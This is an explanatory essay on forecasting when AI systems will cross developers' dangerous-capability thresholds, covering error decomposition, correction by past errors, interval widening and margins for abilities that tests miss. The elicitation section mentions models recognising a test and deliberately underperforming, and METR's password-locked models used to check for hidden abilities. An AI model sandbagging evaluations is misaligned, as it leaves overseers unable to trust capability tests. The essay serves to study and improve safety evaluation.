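# Correctable and irreducible error in forecasts of dangerous AI capabilities

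## What a capability threshold forecast says and how it can be wrong

A capability threshold is a level of AI ability at which a developer or government has said that extra safeguards become necessary. Current thresholds mostly cover cyberattacks, the automation of AI research, and help with developing biological and chemical weapons. Because safeguards take time to build and check, developers, governments and independent forecasters try to predict when an AI system will first reach each threshold. Part of the error in these forecasts comes from faults the forecaster could have corrected at the time, such as a habit of predicting late. The rest exists because nobody yet had the facts needed to avoid it. Planners can reduce correctable error by forecasting better, but they have to allow for whatever error remains, usually by starting work on safeguards earlier than the forecast alone would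 suggest.

### What the thresholds are

The *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is OpenAI's policy for testing its models for dangerous abilities. It defines two levels in each area of risk. A model at the High level significantly strengthens existing routes to severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A model at the Critical level opens a route to severe harm that has no ready precedent.

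A model reaches OpenAI's High threshold in biology when it can meaningfully help a novice make a known biological or chemical threat. A novice is anyone with a basic relevant technical background, and the model's help is compared with what that person could do with unlimited use of the tools available in 2021. OpenAI must have safeguards against misuse and stricter security controls in place before it releases such a model.

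The Critical threshold for cybersecurity is more demanding. A model equipped with tools meets it if, without human help, it can find and exploit zero-day flaws (flaws unknown to the software's makers) of every severity in many well-defended critical systems. A model also meets it if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target, given only a general goal. Under the 2025 text, OpenAI must then halt further development until it has specified safeguards adequate to that level. *Path to Astra*, which OpenAI published on 1 September 2026, names Astra as the company's first model to meet this threshold.

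Other developers define their thresholds differently. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) compares the wording of three companies' thresholds. It also cites METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, which found capability thresholds in nine of twelve published safety policies. Google DeepMind's cyber threshold depends on how much additional harm a model is expected to cause, whereas OpenAI's thresholds depend on what the model can do. A model can therefore reach OpenAI's High level without crossing Google DeepMind's threshold. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, dropped cyberattacks as a threshold category in February 2026. Anyone asking when AI will cross a cyber threshold has to specify which developer's threshold they mean.

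Developers could in principle skip abilities and state how much risk they will accept, for instance a maximum rise in the probability of a costly attack. *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI*, published by the research institute GovAI, describes such risk thresholds as more principled but harder to evaluate reliably. It recommends that companies use risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, then base decisions mainly on the capability thresholds. Most forecasters likewise predict abilities rather than risk.

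### Which date is the forecast about?

The crossing date is the date on which some AI system first reaches a capability threshold, whether or not anyone notices. Outsiders see only announcements, which can come late. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI wrote in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level, a conclusion it had drawn the night before from several days of tests. It then gathered more evidence and ran more evaluations before it designated the model on 1 September. A forecast scored against 1 September is therefore scored against the date of OpenAI's decision, which may be later than the crossing date.

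An announcement can also come early. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes a regulatory filing of 10 November 2026 in which Anthropic declared that it had met its threshold for AI research, which concerns a doubling of the pace at which AI capabilities improve. Anthropic based this on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, not on observation of current models. A day earlier, it had judged that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, and had called that judgement uncertain. Crossings in this area are also slow to confirm. One of OpenAI's two tests for Critical self-improvement requires a full generation of model progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months, so nobody could confirm a crossing on that test until months after the acceleration began.

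Developers also revise the thresholds themselves. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) reached version 3.4 in July 2026, less than three years after version 1.0, and Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August lists updated thresholds for both the automation of AI research and novel biological and chemical weapons. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that OpenAI was rewriting its own framework that same month. A forecaster can judge the technology correctly and still be wrong because a company changed the threshold's definition. A forecast that others can check needs to name the developer and the version of the threshold, and to give a prediction interval, a range that should contain the crossing date with a stated probability such as 90%.

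### How forecasters arrive at a date

In an expert survey, each respondent gives a date or probabilities for several dates, and the organiser reports the median or average. Respondents can draw on knowledge that isn't in any dataset, such as a sense of which research problems are close to being solved. Averaging cancels many individual errors but preserves any bias the respondents share. The usual complaint about surveys of AI experts is that respondents share such a bias, having tended to expect advances later than they came.

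Trend extrapolation starts from measurements of past models and extends the line. A common yardstick is the time horizon: the length of task, in skilled-human time, that a model completes with a stated success rate, usually 50% or 80%. Evaluators time skilled people on a collection of tasks, run the model on the same tasks, and fit a curve to the way its success rate falls as the tasks get longer. The time horizon is the length at which the curve passes 50% (or 80%). A horizon of two hours says nothing about how long the model works, which may be minutes; it means that the model succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person two hours. The doubling time is the time in which the best time horizon doubles. If the trend holds, the wait until a threshold is

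months to crossing = doubling time × log₂(horizon at the threshold ÷ horizon today).

The numerator is the weak point because OpenAI's thresholds are not stated in hours. They refer to novices, known threats and well-defended systems, so a forecaster has to judge what time horizon corresponds to such an ability. An error in that judgement shifts the forecast even if the trend holds.

A third group of forecasters builds models from inputs such as computing power, money and research staff. The modeller projects spending on chips and the price of computing, adds an estimate of the gains from better training methods, converts the total into a level of ability, and finds the date when that level passes the threshold. Unlike a line drawn through past results, such a model can respond to changes in its inputs, so if investment collapses, the projected date becomes later. But each step adds error,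 and the step from computing power to a specific dangerous ability is a matter of judgement here as well.

### An invented example

This example and its numbers are invented. The best AI model's measured time horizon is three doublings below a threshold, so it would have to grow eightfold to reach it. The horizon doubles every four months. The safeguards required at the threshold take nine months to build.

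The plain forecast is three doublings at four months each, or twelve months. A developer that starts work today will have its safeguards ready in nine months, which leaves only three months of slack before the predicted crossing. If each doubling takes five months instead of four, the crossing comes after fifteen months, but if each takes three, it comes after nine, just as the safeguards are due.

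### Splitting the error

Statisticians often score the forecast of a date by its squared error, so that a miss of six months counts four times as much as a miss of three. Over many forecasts the average squared error splits exactly into parts with different causes. Write T for the crossing date, F for the forecast, and K for everything that a forecaster could have known on the day. Write M for the average of T given K, which is the best possible forecast by this score. The miss, F − T, is the sum of F − M and M − T. The gap M − T averages zero whatever K happens to contain, and the forecaster has no advance knowledge of it, so the cross-term drops out when one squares the sum and takes the average. What remains is

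average of (F − T)² = (average of F − T)² + variance of (F − M) + average variance of T given K.

The first term on the right is squared bias. Bias is the average error of a set of forecasts in one direction, for example always too late. The second term measures the forecaster's inconsistency, meaning departures from the best possible forecast that vary from one occasion to another. These occur because the forecaster started the trend at a different model, misread a result, or overlooked available evidence. The last term is the variance of the outcome given what was known. This is the irreducible error in squared form, and it would remain even if F equalled M every time.

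Some more invented numbers show how the terms combine. Suppose forecasts like the one in the example run three months late on average, the forecaster's inconsistency has a standard deviation of two months, and the crossing date, given everything known today, has a standard deviation of four months. The expected squared error is 9 + 4 + 16 = 29, so a typical miss is the square root of 29, or about 5.4 months. Removing all the bias and inconsistency would cut the expected squared error by 45%, but the typical miss would shrink only to four months, which is still more than the three months of slack.

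Squared error gives a forecast the same penalty whether a model crosses the threshold a year earlier than predicted or a year later. A developer has reason to treat the early crossing as worse, because it leaves a dangerous model without safeguards, while a late crossing means the safeguards are finished before they are needed.

### Bias, information and noise

The best-known attempt to measure these parts comes from political forecasting. In *Bias, Information, Noise*, Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues (2021) analysed a tournament, sponsored by a US intelligence research agency from 2011 to 2015, in which thousands of people gave probabilities for events such as Serbia becoming a candidate for European Union membership. In their model, each event has a hidden score, which is the sum of all past and future signals that bear on it, and the event happens if the score is positive. Each forecaster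 estimates this score. Bias is the difference between the average estimate and the average score. Information is the covariance between the estimates and the score, on a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 means omniscience. Noise is the variance in the estimates that remains after subtracting that covariance.

Their example asks for the probability that two tosses of a fair coin both land heads. A forecaster who knows nothing more should say 0.25. One who believes the coin lands heads 60% of the time says 0.36, and the difference is bias. One who has seen the first toss says 0 or 0.5, depending on the result, and this variation is information because it is correlated with the outcome. One who has seen an unrelated toss and mistakes it for the first also says 0 or 0.5, with the same frequencies, but this variation is noise because it is unrelated to the outcome.

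On questions thirty days from their resolution, Satopää and colleagues estimated that removing all noise would cut ordinary forecasters' error, measured by the Brier score, by about half. (The Brier score is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, counted as 0 or 1.) Removing bias would cut it by roughly a quarter, and supplying the missing information by another quarter. The organisers designed training to reduce bias, but it worked almost entirely by reducing noise. Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues found in *Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators* that simple averaging of many forecasts also works almost entirely by reducing noise. The best forecasters, whom the organisers picked from the top 2% each year and put into teams, had about a quarter of the noise of untrained individuals. A month before resolution, their information level was 0.60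 out of a possible 1, against 0.32 for untrained individuals. The shortfall from 1 includes both signals they missed and signals that did not exist yet.

These proportions do not carry over to AI thresholds. The questions were political, and the data cover only the last sixty days before each question was resolved, whereas a threshold forecast may look years ahead. The model also treats events as independent, which is a fair approximation for bond yields and Arctic sea ice but a poor one for AI, because a single improvement in training can bring forward several crossings at once. Satopää and colleagues consider it difficult, and arguably impossible, to separate noise from bias in forecasts of a single event. They had between 87 and 191 questions for each comparison, but AI developers have declared only a handful of crossings, so any estimate of bias in this field rests on little evidence.

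### Chance and ignorance

People often attribute error they cannot remove to chance and error they could remove to ignorance, and call the first aleatory and the second epistemic. *Aleatory or epistemic?* (Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen, 2009), a paper on engineering risk, defines an uncertainty as epistemic if the modeller sees a possibility of reducing it by gathering more data or refining the model, and as aleatory if the modeller sees none. The label therefore depends on the modeller and on the data and models available.

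Earthquake engineers regularly face this problem. According to *Classification of Aleatory Variability and Epistemic Uncertainty for Probabilistic Seismic Hazard Analyses*, simpler models generally have larger aleatory variability, and some earthquake scientists have concluded that the distinction between aleatory variability and epistemic uncertainty is arbitrary. The paper argues that the ambiguity disappears once the analyst has chosen a model.

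The same is true of AI forecasts. An analyst might plot AI models' time horizons against their release dates and draw a line through them. Some models fall above the line and some below, and with only release dates to go on, the analyst has to treat that scatter as chance. A second analyst adds the computing power that went into each model and finds that it accounts for part of the scatter. Although the AI systems are the same, that part now counts as ignorance, because the second analyst can reduce it by finding out how much computing power the next models will get.

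People have to estimate even the size of the chance element. *Aleatory and epistemic uncertainty in reliability analysis* gives the example of wind on a building. The wind is random, but engineers know its statistics only from limited records, and they learn more about them as the records grow. Likewise, the developer in the invented example is unsure both how long the next doubling will take and whether four months is the right average.

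Irreducible error is the error that no adjustment available on the day of the forecast would have removed. It can come from missing data as well as from chance. If two more years of data would settle whether doublings take three months or five, the uncertainty is epistemic by Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen's definition, but the resulting error is irreducible for today's forecaster, who cannot have those data.

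### The same error at three years and at three months

How much error is irreducible therefore depends on when the forecast is made. In the two-coin example, the best forecast of two heads before the first toss is 0.25, with an expected squared error of 0.1875. The expected squared error of the best forecast falls to 0.125 after the first toss and to zero after the second. All of the 0.1875 is irreducible before the first toss, but any error that remains after both tosses is correctable, because the forecaster could look at the coins.

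The invented example gives a rougher version in months. Its crossing date had a standard deviation of four months when forecast twelve months ahead. If the length of each doubling varies independently of the others, the variance grows in proportion to the distance, so the standard deviation is about seven months for a forecast made three years ahead and two months for one made three months ahead. If slow doublings tend to follow one another, the standard deviation grows faster with distance, reaching twelve months at three years in the extreme case. A crossing six months later than predicted is therefore unremarkable when the forecast was made three years ahead, even if the forecaster made no mistakes. The same miss in a forecast made three months ahead is at least three standard deviations out, and is more likely to come from a mistake that somebody could have caught.

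In September 2023, a forecast of when OpenAI's Astra would cross the capability threshold depended on investments, training methods and test results that did not yet exist. By the first week of August 2026, OpenAI had run the model through internal cyber evaluations, and a forecaster with those results could have removed most of the error that was irreducible three years earlier. The public did not learn of the results until 7 August, so for some days only forecasters inside the company could have corrected that error. This is one reason why a claim that nobody could have predicted a crossing needs to specify a date and what information the forecaster had.

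### Four views of what a forecaster can remove

People who work on threshold forecasts disagree about how much of the error is correctable and how to correct it. Researchers from the forecasting tournaments, including Satopää and colleagues, hold that one can in principle identify the direction and size of bias, which suggests adjusting new forecasts by the errors of old ones. Developers tend to worry about the starting point, because a test may understate what a model can do. If a model may be underperforming on purpose and testers cannot overcome the problem, OpenAI has them use a conservative upper bound on the results. In the invented example, this would put the model fewer than three doublings from the threshold. Analysts who build forecasts from inputs attribute much of the apparent error to changed circumstances, and prefer forecasts that hold only under stated conditions of computing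 power, investment and policy. Researchers who study abrupt jumps in ability disagree with all of these groups, arguing that earlier models show no usable sign of some surprising capabilities. Anthropic's August 2026 report lists the possibility of a sudden change in relevant capabilities with scale among the limitations of its risk assessment.

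## The case for adjusting forecasts by their past errors

A forecaster who has often predicted AI milestones too late can move the next prediction earlier by the usual error. This can work even if nobody knows why the earlier predictions were late. It requires a record of forecasts with known outcomes, errors mostly in one direction, and some reason to think the next forecast resembles the old ones.

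### The 2022 tournament

In 2022, 169 people made predictions about AI, climate change, nuclear weapons and pandemics in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Some were experts in one of these fields, and others were superforecasters, people with a proven record of accurate prediction. The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the tournament, reports in its summary *What did forecasters get right and wrong* that 38 of the 172 questions had known outcomes by mid-2025.

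Four of these questions concerned AI test results. Three were about scores on MATH (competition mathematics problems), MMLU (multiple-choice exam questions in dozens of subjects) and QuALITY (a reading test with long passages). The fourth asked when an AI system would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. AI systems reached gold-medal standard in July 2025. The table gives the probability each group assigned to what happened.

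| Outcome | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

When an outcome that a forecaster gave a 25% chance happens, the forecast was not necessarily mistaken, since such outcomes should happen a quarter of the time. But all eight probabilities lie below 50%, which suggests bias. Suppose each one is the chance the group gave to a result at least that good, and the four results are independent. Unbiased forecasters would then produce an average as low as the experts' about once in 25 tries, and one as low as the superforecasters' about once in a thousand. However, the results were not independent, because the same improvements in language models helped with all four tests. If they amount to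 one surprise counted four times, the averages are no more surprising than a single event with a 25% or 10% chance. The strength of the evidence lies somewhere between these two cases.

Other contests make it less likely that the errors were a single run of bad luck. In mid-2021, Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning professor, had professional forecasters predict progress on MATH and MMLU. According to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), they underestimated it, and forecasters did so again in his follow-up contest for 2023, after the first surprise had become public.

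Participants in the 2022 tournament overestimated progress in some technologies other than AI. Superforecasters' median prediction for the 2024 cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $4.50 per kilogram and the experts' was $3.50, but the actual cost was $7.50. Both groups also predicted that machines would capture at least thirty times as much carbon dioxide from the air as was actually captured. Because participants were not pessimistic about technology in general, any correction for predicting progress too late has to be estimated from forecasts about AI.

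A simpler remedy would be to replace people's judgement with a trend line. Individual participants failed to beat an algorithm that extended the current trend, and their pooled forecasts showed no advantage over it. The Forecasting Research Institute attributes this partly to the many questions about rare events and slow-moving quantities. The comparison covers all 38 questions, not only those about AI, so it doesn't show that trend lines beat judgement on AI.

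### The virology forecasts

A later study dealt with biological risk, which is closer than reading tests and school mathematics to the thresholds that developers use. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 top generalist forecasters estimated the risk that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths, and considered how AI might change that risk. One of the AI abilities they considered was matching the best of several teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, which has questions about fixing experiments that have gone wrong.

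The median expert put the annual risk at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI matched the top team. Most participants expected this to happen after 2030. The institute then worked with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, to measure how human teams and current models performed. They found that OpenAI's o3 had matched the top virologists by April 2025, within months of the survey.

An AI system might match virologists on written questions without reaching OpenAI's High level in biology, because it could answer experts' questions well without giving a novice the practical skill to carry out the work. Results also vary between tests of laboratory knowledge. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that all the OpenAI models it compares, including o3, beat the average human score of 40% on 350 virology questions from SecureBio. But on 108 questions about faulty laboratory protocols,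 they all scored below 42%, the median score of 19 scientists with doctorates. An early result on one biological test is weak evidence that other biological abilities will also come early.

### From past errors to a correction

The usual way to correct a forecast of a date is to compare waits. For each past case, divide the actual wait by the forecast wait, both counted from the day of the forecast. Take the logarithm of each ratio, average the logarithms, and convert the average back into a ratio. If f stands for a forecast wait and a for the actual one, the correction is

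corrected wait = new forecast wait × exp(average of ln(a ÷ f)).

Logarithms treat taking half the forecast time and taking twice the forecast time as equal and opposite errors. If one event does the first and another does the second, the plain average of the ratios 0.5 and 2 is 1.25, which would imply that events usually take longer than forecast. The logarithms, −0.69 and 0.69, average zero. Ratios also put forecasts made one year and ten years ahead on the same scale.

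In the invented example, the developer's plain forecast was twelve months. Suppose it also has three past forecasts, likewise invented. It forecast crossings in 20, 12 and 16 months, and they came in 12, 9 and 15. The ratios of actual to forecast time are 0.6, 0.75 and 0.94, and their logarithms average −0.29, which converts back to 0.75. Past crossings typically came at three quarters of the forecast time, so the twelve-month forecast becomes nine. That removes the three months of slack, so the developer has to begin work on its safeguards today.

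Forecasts whose events haven't happened yet have no final ratio, but leaving them out of the average makes forecasts look more biased toward late dates than they are, because events that arrive early enter the record first. The biorisk study has this problem. Its participants considered thirteen scenarios for AI capabilities, and when the institute announced the results, it reported one ability as achieved and a second as probably achieved. The others could still come later than predicted. In the invented record, suppose a fourth crossing was due after 12 months and hasn't happened after 18. Its ratio is already at least 1.5. Including it raises the average ratio from 0.75 to at least 0.89, and the corrected forecast from nine months to at least 10.7 months.

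If an event happened before the forecast, the actual wait is zero or less, so the logarithm of the ratio is undefined. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, the paper on the biorisk study, describes the virology result as already achieved when its researchers checked. An analyst could enter a small positive wait for such a case, but the result depends heavily on the number chosen. For a forecast of 70 months, entering one month gives a ratio of 1/70, and entering six gives about 1/12. The median of the logarithms is safer than the average here because one extreme case has little effect on it.

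Each ratio partly reflects luck. Google and OpenAI each solved five of the six problems at the 2025 Olympiad, just enough for gold. Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) judges that those five were no harder than problems AI systems could already solve, and that the sixth was much harder than any they had solved. If a second problem had been that hard, AI systems would probably not have won gold until at least the next annual contest. The forecasters would then have looked a year less pessimistic, even though the AI systems would have been the same.

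### Which past cases to use

The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky argued that people who plan a project reason too much from its details and too little from how similar projects turned out. In reference class forecasting, the planner first chooses a group of similar past projects, a problem that planners of roads and railways have long faced. The planner then records how far each project's outcome departed from its forecast and uses that record to adjust the new forecast. The size of the adjustment depends on how much risk the planner will accept. A planner who accepts a 50% chance of exceeding the adjusted forecast uses the median past overrun, and one who accepts only a 20% chance uses the overrun that 80% of past projects stayed within.

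The UK Treasury has made this kind of correction part of public spending appraisal. In its guidance on optimism bias, the Treasury tells officials to add up to 25% to the planned duration of an unusual civil engineering project and up to 66% to its capital cost. The percentages come from a review of past public projects. Officials can reduce these additions as they deal with the known causes of overruns.

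Construction projects tend to finish late, but the AI results above came early, so the adjustment shortens the forecast instead of lengthening it. A developer worried about an early crossing would also consider worse cases than the typical one. In the invented example, the lowest of the three past ratios was 0.6, which shortens the twelve-month forecast to 7.2 months. The safeguards would then be almost two months late.

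Government officials can compare a new road or building with hundreds of earlier ones, but it is less obvious what to compare an AI threshold with. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scores his own predictions alongside those of experts, superforecasters and company leaders. He had predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, and 97% in 2030. AI scored 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. If he made the forecasts when he joined the forecasting panel in August 2025, the actual waits were roughly a quarter and a fifth as long as he predicted. But his prediction that the 80% time horizon would reach six hours by the end of 2026 still appeared on track in October, so correcting it by the FrontierMath ratio would have made it less accurate.

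The right correction also depends on who made the forecast. Todd found that superforecasters and the general public predicted progress that was much too slow, experts less so, and company leaders predicted progress that was slightly too fast. A developer that applied the superforecasters' ratio to its own executives' predictions would make them worse. The ranking of the other groups also varies between studies. Experts came closer than superforecasters on AI in the 2022 tournament, but *The AI Risk Spectrum* reports that experts had underestimated progress more than the forecasters in Steinhardt's contest. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that superforecasters beat biosecurity and virology experts at predicting the results of a wet-lab trial.

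The cause of the past errors also matters. If they arose because tests missed some abilities, and the developer has already added a margin for this, adjusting the forecast by its past errors may correct for the same problem twice.

### When there are few past cases

A correction estimated from a few cases has its own error. The three invented ratios average 0.75, but the usual 95% range for the underlying ratio is about 0.43 to 1.31. The corrected forecast could therefore be anywhere from five to almost sixteen months, and the developer cannot rule out that its forecasts are unbiased.

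The correction may still be worth making. In the invented example, bias made up 9 of the expected squared error of 29. If the developer knew the bias exactly, removing it would leave 20. But the developer has to estimate the bias from past errors that each have a variance of 20, so the correction adds 20 divided by the number of past cases. With two cases, the expected squared error after correction is 20 + 10 = 30, slightly worse than the original 29. With three it is 26.7, and with ten it is 22. These figures assume that the past errors are independent. Errors that share a cause, such as those on the four AI results in the tournament, give a less accurate estimate of the bias than the same number of independent errors.

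A cautious analyst can apply only part of the correction, a method that statisticians call shrinkage. A common rule multiplies the average log ratio by

n ÷ (n + k),

where n is the number of past cases. The constant k is the variance of individual log ratios around their average, divided by the variance that the analyst expects in the bias from one group of forecasters to another. It is large when individual results are erratic and lasting biases are usually small. If k is 3, one past case earns a quarter of the correction, three earn half and nine earn three quarters. The developer with three cases would then multiply its forecast by 0.87 instead of 0.75 and expect the crossing in 10.4 months. It would have 1.4 months of slack instead of none.

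The analyst still has to choose k, and the record on AI thresholds is too short to settle the choice. Someone who thinks the tournament, the contests and the virology study all reflect one lasting tendency will choose a small k and correct almost fully, while a sceptic who thinks they are the same surprise seen several times will choose a larger k and correct less.

### Widening the interval

Past errors can also show that forecasters are too sure of themselves. Suppose a forecaster has given many 90% prediction intervals, but only 60% of the outcomes fell inside them. If the errors follow a normal distribution, a true 90% interval reaches 1.645 standard deviations on each side of the centre, while an interval that contains 60% of outcomes reaches only 0.842. The forecaster should therefore multiply the width of their intervals by 1.645 ÷ 0.842, or about 1.95.

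For waits, it is better to widen the interval on the logarithmic scale, because widening it in months can push the early end below zero. Suppose the developer's twelve-month forecast had an interval of 8 to 18 months, a factor of 1.5 in each direction. Raising 1.5 to the power 1.95 gives about 2.2, so the interval becomes roughly 5 to 27 months. If the developer also moves the centre to nine months, the interval becomes about 4 to 20 months. At the early end, the model crosses the threshold five months before the safeguards are ready.

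But intervals of the right width also contain only 60% of outcomes if their centres lie 1.4 standard deviations too late. Moving the centres earlier then fixes the whole problem, and widening the intervals as well would make them far too wide. Misses on both sides suggest that the intervals are too narrow, while misses almost entirely on the early side suggest bias. It makes sense to correct the centres first and count the misses again before deciding how much to widen the intervals.

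If six of ten past outcomes fell inside the stated intervals, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 26% to 88%. The factor needed to widen the intervals would then range from almost 5 at the low end of that rate to barely above 1 at the high end.

Conformal prediction sets a margin for the next forecast without assuming that errors are normally distributed. The analyst ranks past errors by size, ignoring their direction, and uses one of the largest as the margin. The method assumes that the past and new cases are exchangeable, meaning that any order of the errors was equally likely. The new error is then equally likely to take any place in the ranking. With nine past errors there are ten places, so the new error has a one in ten chance of being the largest. A margin equal to the largest past error therefore captures the outcome 90% of the time. With eight past errors, the chance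 is eight in nine, or 88.9%, so no past error is large enough to guarantee 90%.

Suppose the largest of nine past errors was a factor of two. The interval around the corrected forecast of nine months then runs from 4.5 to 18 months. The analyst has to estimate the correction from cases other than these nine, because errors look smaller when measured on the cases used to set the correction. The 90% coverage rate is an average over many possible sets of nine errors. About one set in twenty will, by chance, produce intervals that contain fewer than 72% of new outcomes.

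Developers have declared only a handful of crossings, so nine is hard to reach. An analyst can make up the shortfall with forecasts of test scores, but must then assume that errors in forecasting FrontierMath or MMLU scores resemble errors in forecasting dangerous capabilities. If progress speeds up between the old cases and the new one, the errors are no longer exchangeable, and more old cases do not help.

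### If forecasters have already learned

Forecasters can also learn about their past errors and adjust for them. If they have already moved their predictions earlier, an analyst who applies the old correction will correct for the same error twice.

Todd describes this kind of learning. In early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often forecast a point halfway between the faster and slower trends. He also overlooked that, when scores on a test are low, a rise from 2% to 4% can represent as much progress as one from 10% to 20%. He corrected both mistakes by the end of 2025 and says that his forecasts were more accurate afterwards. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* provides some evidence beyond his account, as it found that most median forecasts in a survey for that year were close to the results.

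An analysis published by the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy casts doubt on whether forecasters had a general bias to correct. It examined AI questions on the public forecasting site Metaculus and recorded where each true value fell within the range of predicted values. If forecasters lean neither way, the true values should be spread evenly across that range. A statistical test across all the tournament questions found no significant departure from an even spread. But the analysis used the predictions that stood when each question closed, by which time forecasters had seen most of the available evidence. Their forecasts from several years ahead, the kind that planners of safeguards often need, may still have erred in one direction.

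Forecasters in Steinhardt's contests were surprised a second time after the first, which counts against the idea that they learn quickly. In October 2026, Todd still judged that almost everyone had forecast too little progress over the previous eighteen months. Forecasters may well learn about the test that surprised them and still expect too little progress on the next one.

In the invented example, the full correction shortens the forecast from twelve months to nine. If forecasters have already removed half of their old bias, measured on the logarithmic scale, the correct forecast is 10.4 months, so the corrected forecast is about a month and a half too early and the uncorrected one about a month and a half too late. If they have removed all of it, the corrected forecast is three months too early. For a developer that fears an unprotected crossing more than starting too soon, being early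 is the less serious mistake, so full correction can be sensible even when forecasters have probably learned something.

The developer can test whether the correction helps by keeping two versions of every new forecast, with and without it, and scoring both as outcomes arrive. Predictions of test results a few months ahead could be scored sooner than predictions about the thresholds themselves, but they would be weaker evidence about forecasts that look several years ahead.

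## The case for adding a margin for abilities that tests miss

People who test AI models often suspect that forecasts predict dangerous capabilities too late because they start from test results that understate what models can already do. The elicitation gap is the difference between what a test gets out of a model and what a skilled user with time and tools could get out of it. A forecaster who adds an allowance for this gap, called an elicitation margin, places today's model closer to the threshold for dangerous capabilities and so predicts that models will cross it sooner.

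Success on a test is more informative about a model's abilities than failure. A model that breaks into a test network has the ability to do so, but when a model fails, it may lack the ability, or the testers may have set it up badly or stopped it too soon.

### Where the gap comes from

Some failures have trivial causes. In guidelines for getting the most out of a model under test, METR (2024) lists software that accidentally cuts off the task instructions, models that refuse on ethical grounds, and models that submit unchecked answers with most of their budget unused. Other failures come from the harness, the program that passes the model's commands to tools such as a browser and controls how much of the model's earlier work stays in its input. Testers also limit how much text a model can process, because long runs cost money. Even a well-run test measures the model only as it is that day,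 and users may later write better prompts or fine-tune it (train it further on examples of a particular task).

A model may also recognise a test and deliberately underperform, even with better tools and a larger budget. METR suggests that testers try their methods on a "password-locked" model, one trained to hide an ability unless the prompt contains a password. If the testers cannot bring out an ability they know is there, their failure to find one in another model is only weak evidence that it is absent.

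METR's guidelines tell testers to reduce the gap between a model's measured and actual abilities as far as they can before adding a margin. If a run fails because of a bug or a refusal, the testers fix the problem or count the run as a success. If the model reasons wrongly about a difficult concept, they try to improve its performance on practice tasks, but any such failure that remains in the final test still counts as a failure. At the end, they declare that they know of no easy way to raise the score dramatically and that their margin is large enough. METR called these recommendations informed guesses because it had not yet run a full evaluation this way.

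### Gains measured in training compute

By 2023, developers had many ways to improve a finished model, but had tried them on different tasks, which made them hard to compare. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, put them on one scale, the compute-equivalent gain. It is the factor by which a developer would have had to increase the computing power used in training to get the same improvement. If a model trained with compute C reaches a certain score with the enhancement, and a model without it needs compute C′ to reach that score, then

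compute-equivalent gain = C′ ÷ C.

In one case that Davidson and colleagues examined, a model with 6 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) wrote 100 solutions to each math word problem, and a copy trained to judge solutions picked the best. Together they outscored a 175-billion-parameter model trained with about 26 times as much compute, so the gain was more than 26. Training the judge took about 0.05% of the compute used for the original training. Most of the enhancements they examined had gains above 5, and fine-tuning typically took less than 1% of the original training compute. Someone who can't afford to train a leading model might therefore still be able to improve one.

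If training compute grows at a steady rate, a gain converts into time:

years = ln(compute-equivalent gain) ÷ ln(yearly growth factor of training compute).

If we assume a growth factor of four for illustration, a gain of 5 equals about 14 months and a gain of 26 about 28 months. These conversions are too crude to use as margins. Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments, and the papers they relied on may have used tests that made the new method look better than it was. Many enhancements also help with only one kind of task. On one mathematics test, a formula fitted to the data gave a gain of 1.2 million, and Davidson and colleagues considered some of these estimates implausibly high. A very large gain can mean that extra training compute barely helps on that test. They also suspected diminishing returns from combining enhancements, so multiplying the gains of several would probably overstate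 their combined effect.

Direct measurements from the same period suggested a smaller margin. METR (2024) tested versions of OpenAI's GPT-4 on 195 computer-use and question-answering tasks. The raw model solved 5% of them, and a version that OpenAI had trained further solved 30%. METR then added better tools and prompts, and a second model that chose the best of eight possible actions at each step. This raised the score to 38%, but the increase was not statistically significant. METR tentatively concluded that it is hard to improve a model dramatically once its developer has trained it competently for such work, but still expected substantial room for improvement.

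### Two scores for GPT-6 Astra

A result from September 2026 shows that the gap can still be large. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar puzzle games that come without instructions. Its creator, ARC Prize, tested GPT-6 Astra on it with two harnesses. In the Standard harness, which is the same for every developer's models, the model chooses which notes to carry forward. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that OpenAI designed for its own models. It keeps the model's private reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations instead of letting them overflow. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives these scores for each setting of how much the model reasons before it acts.

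| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

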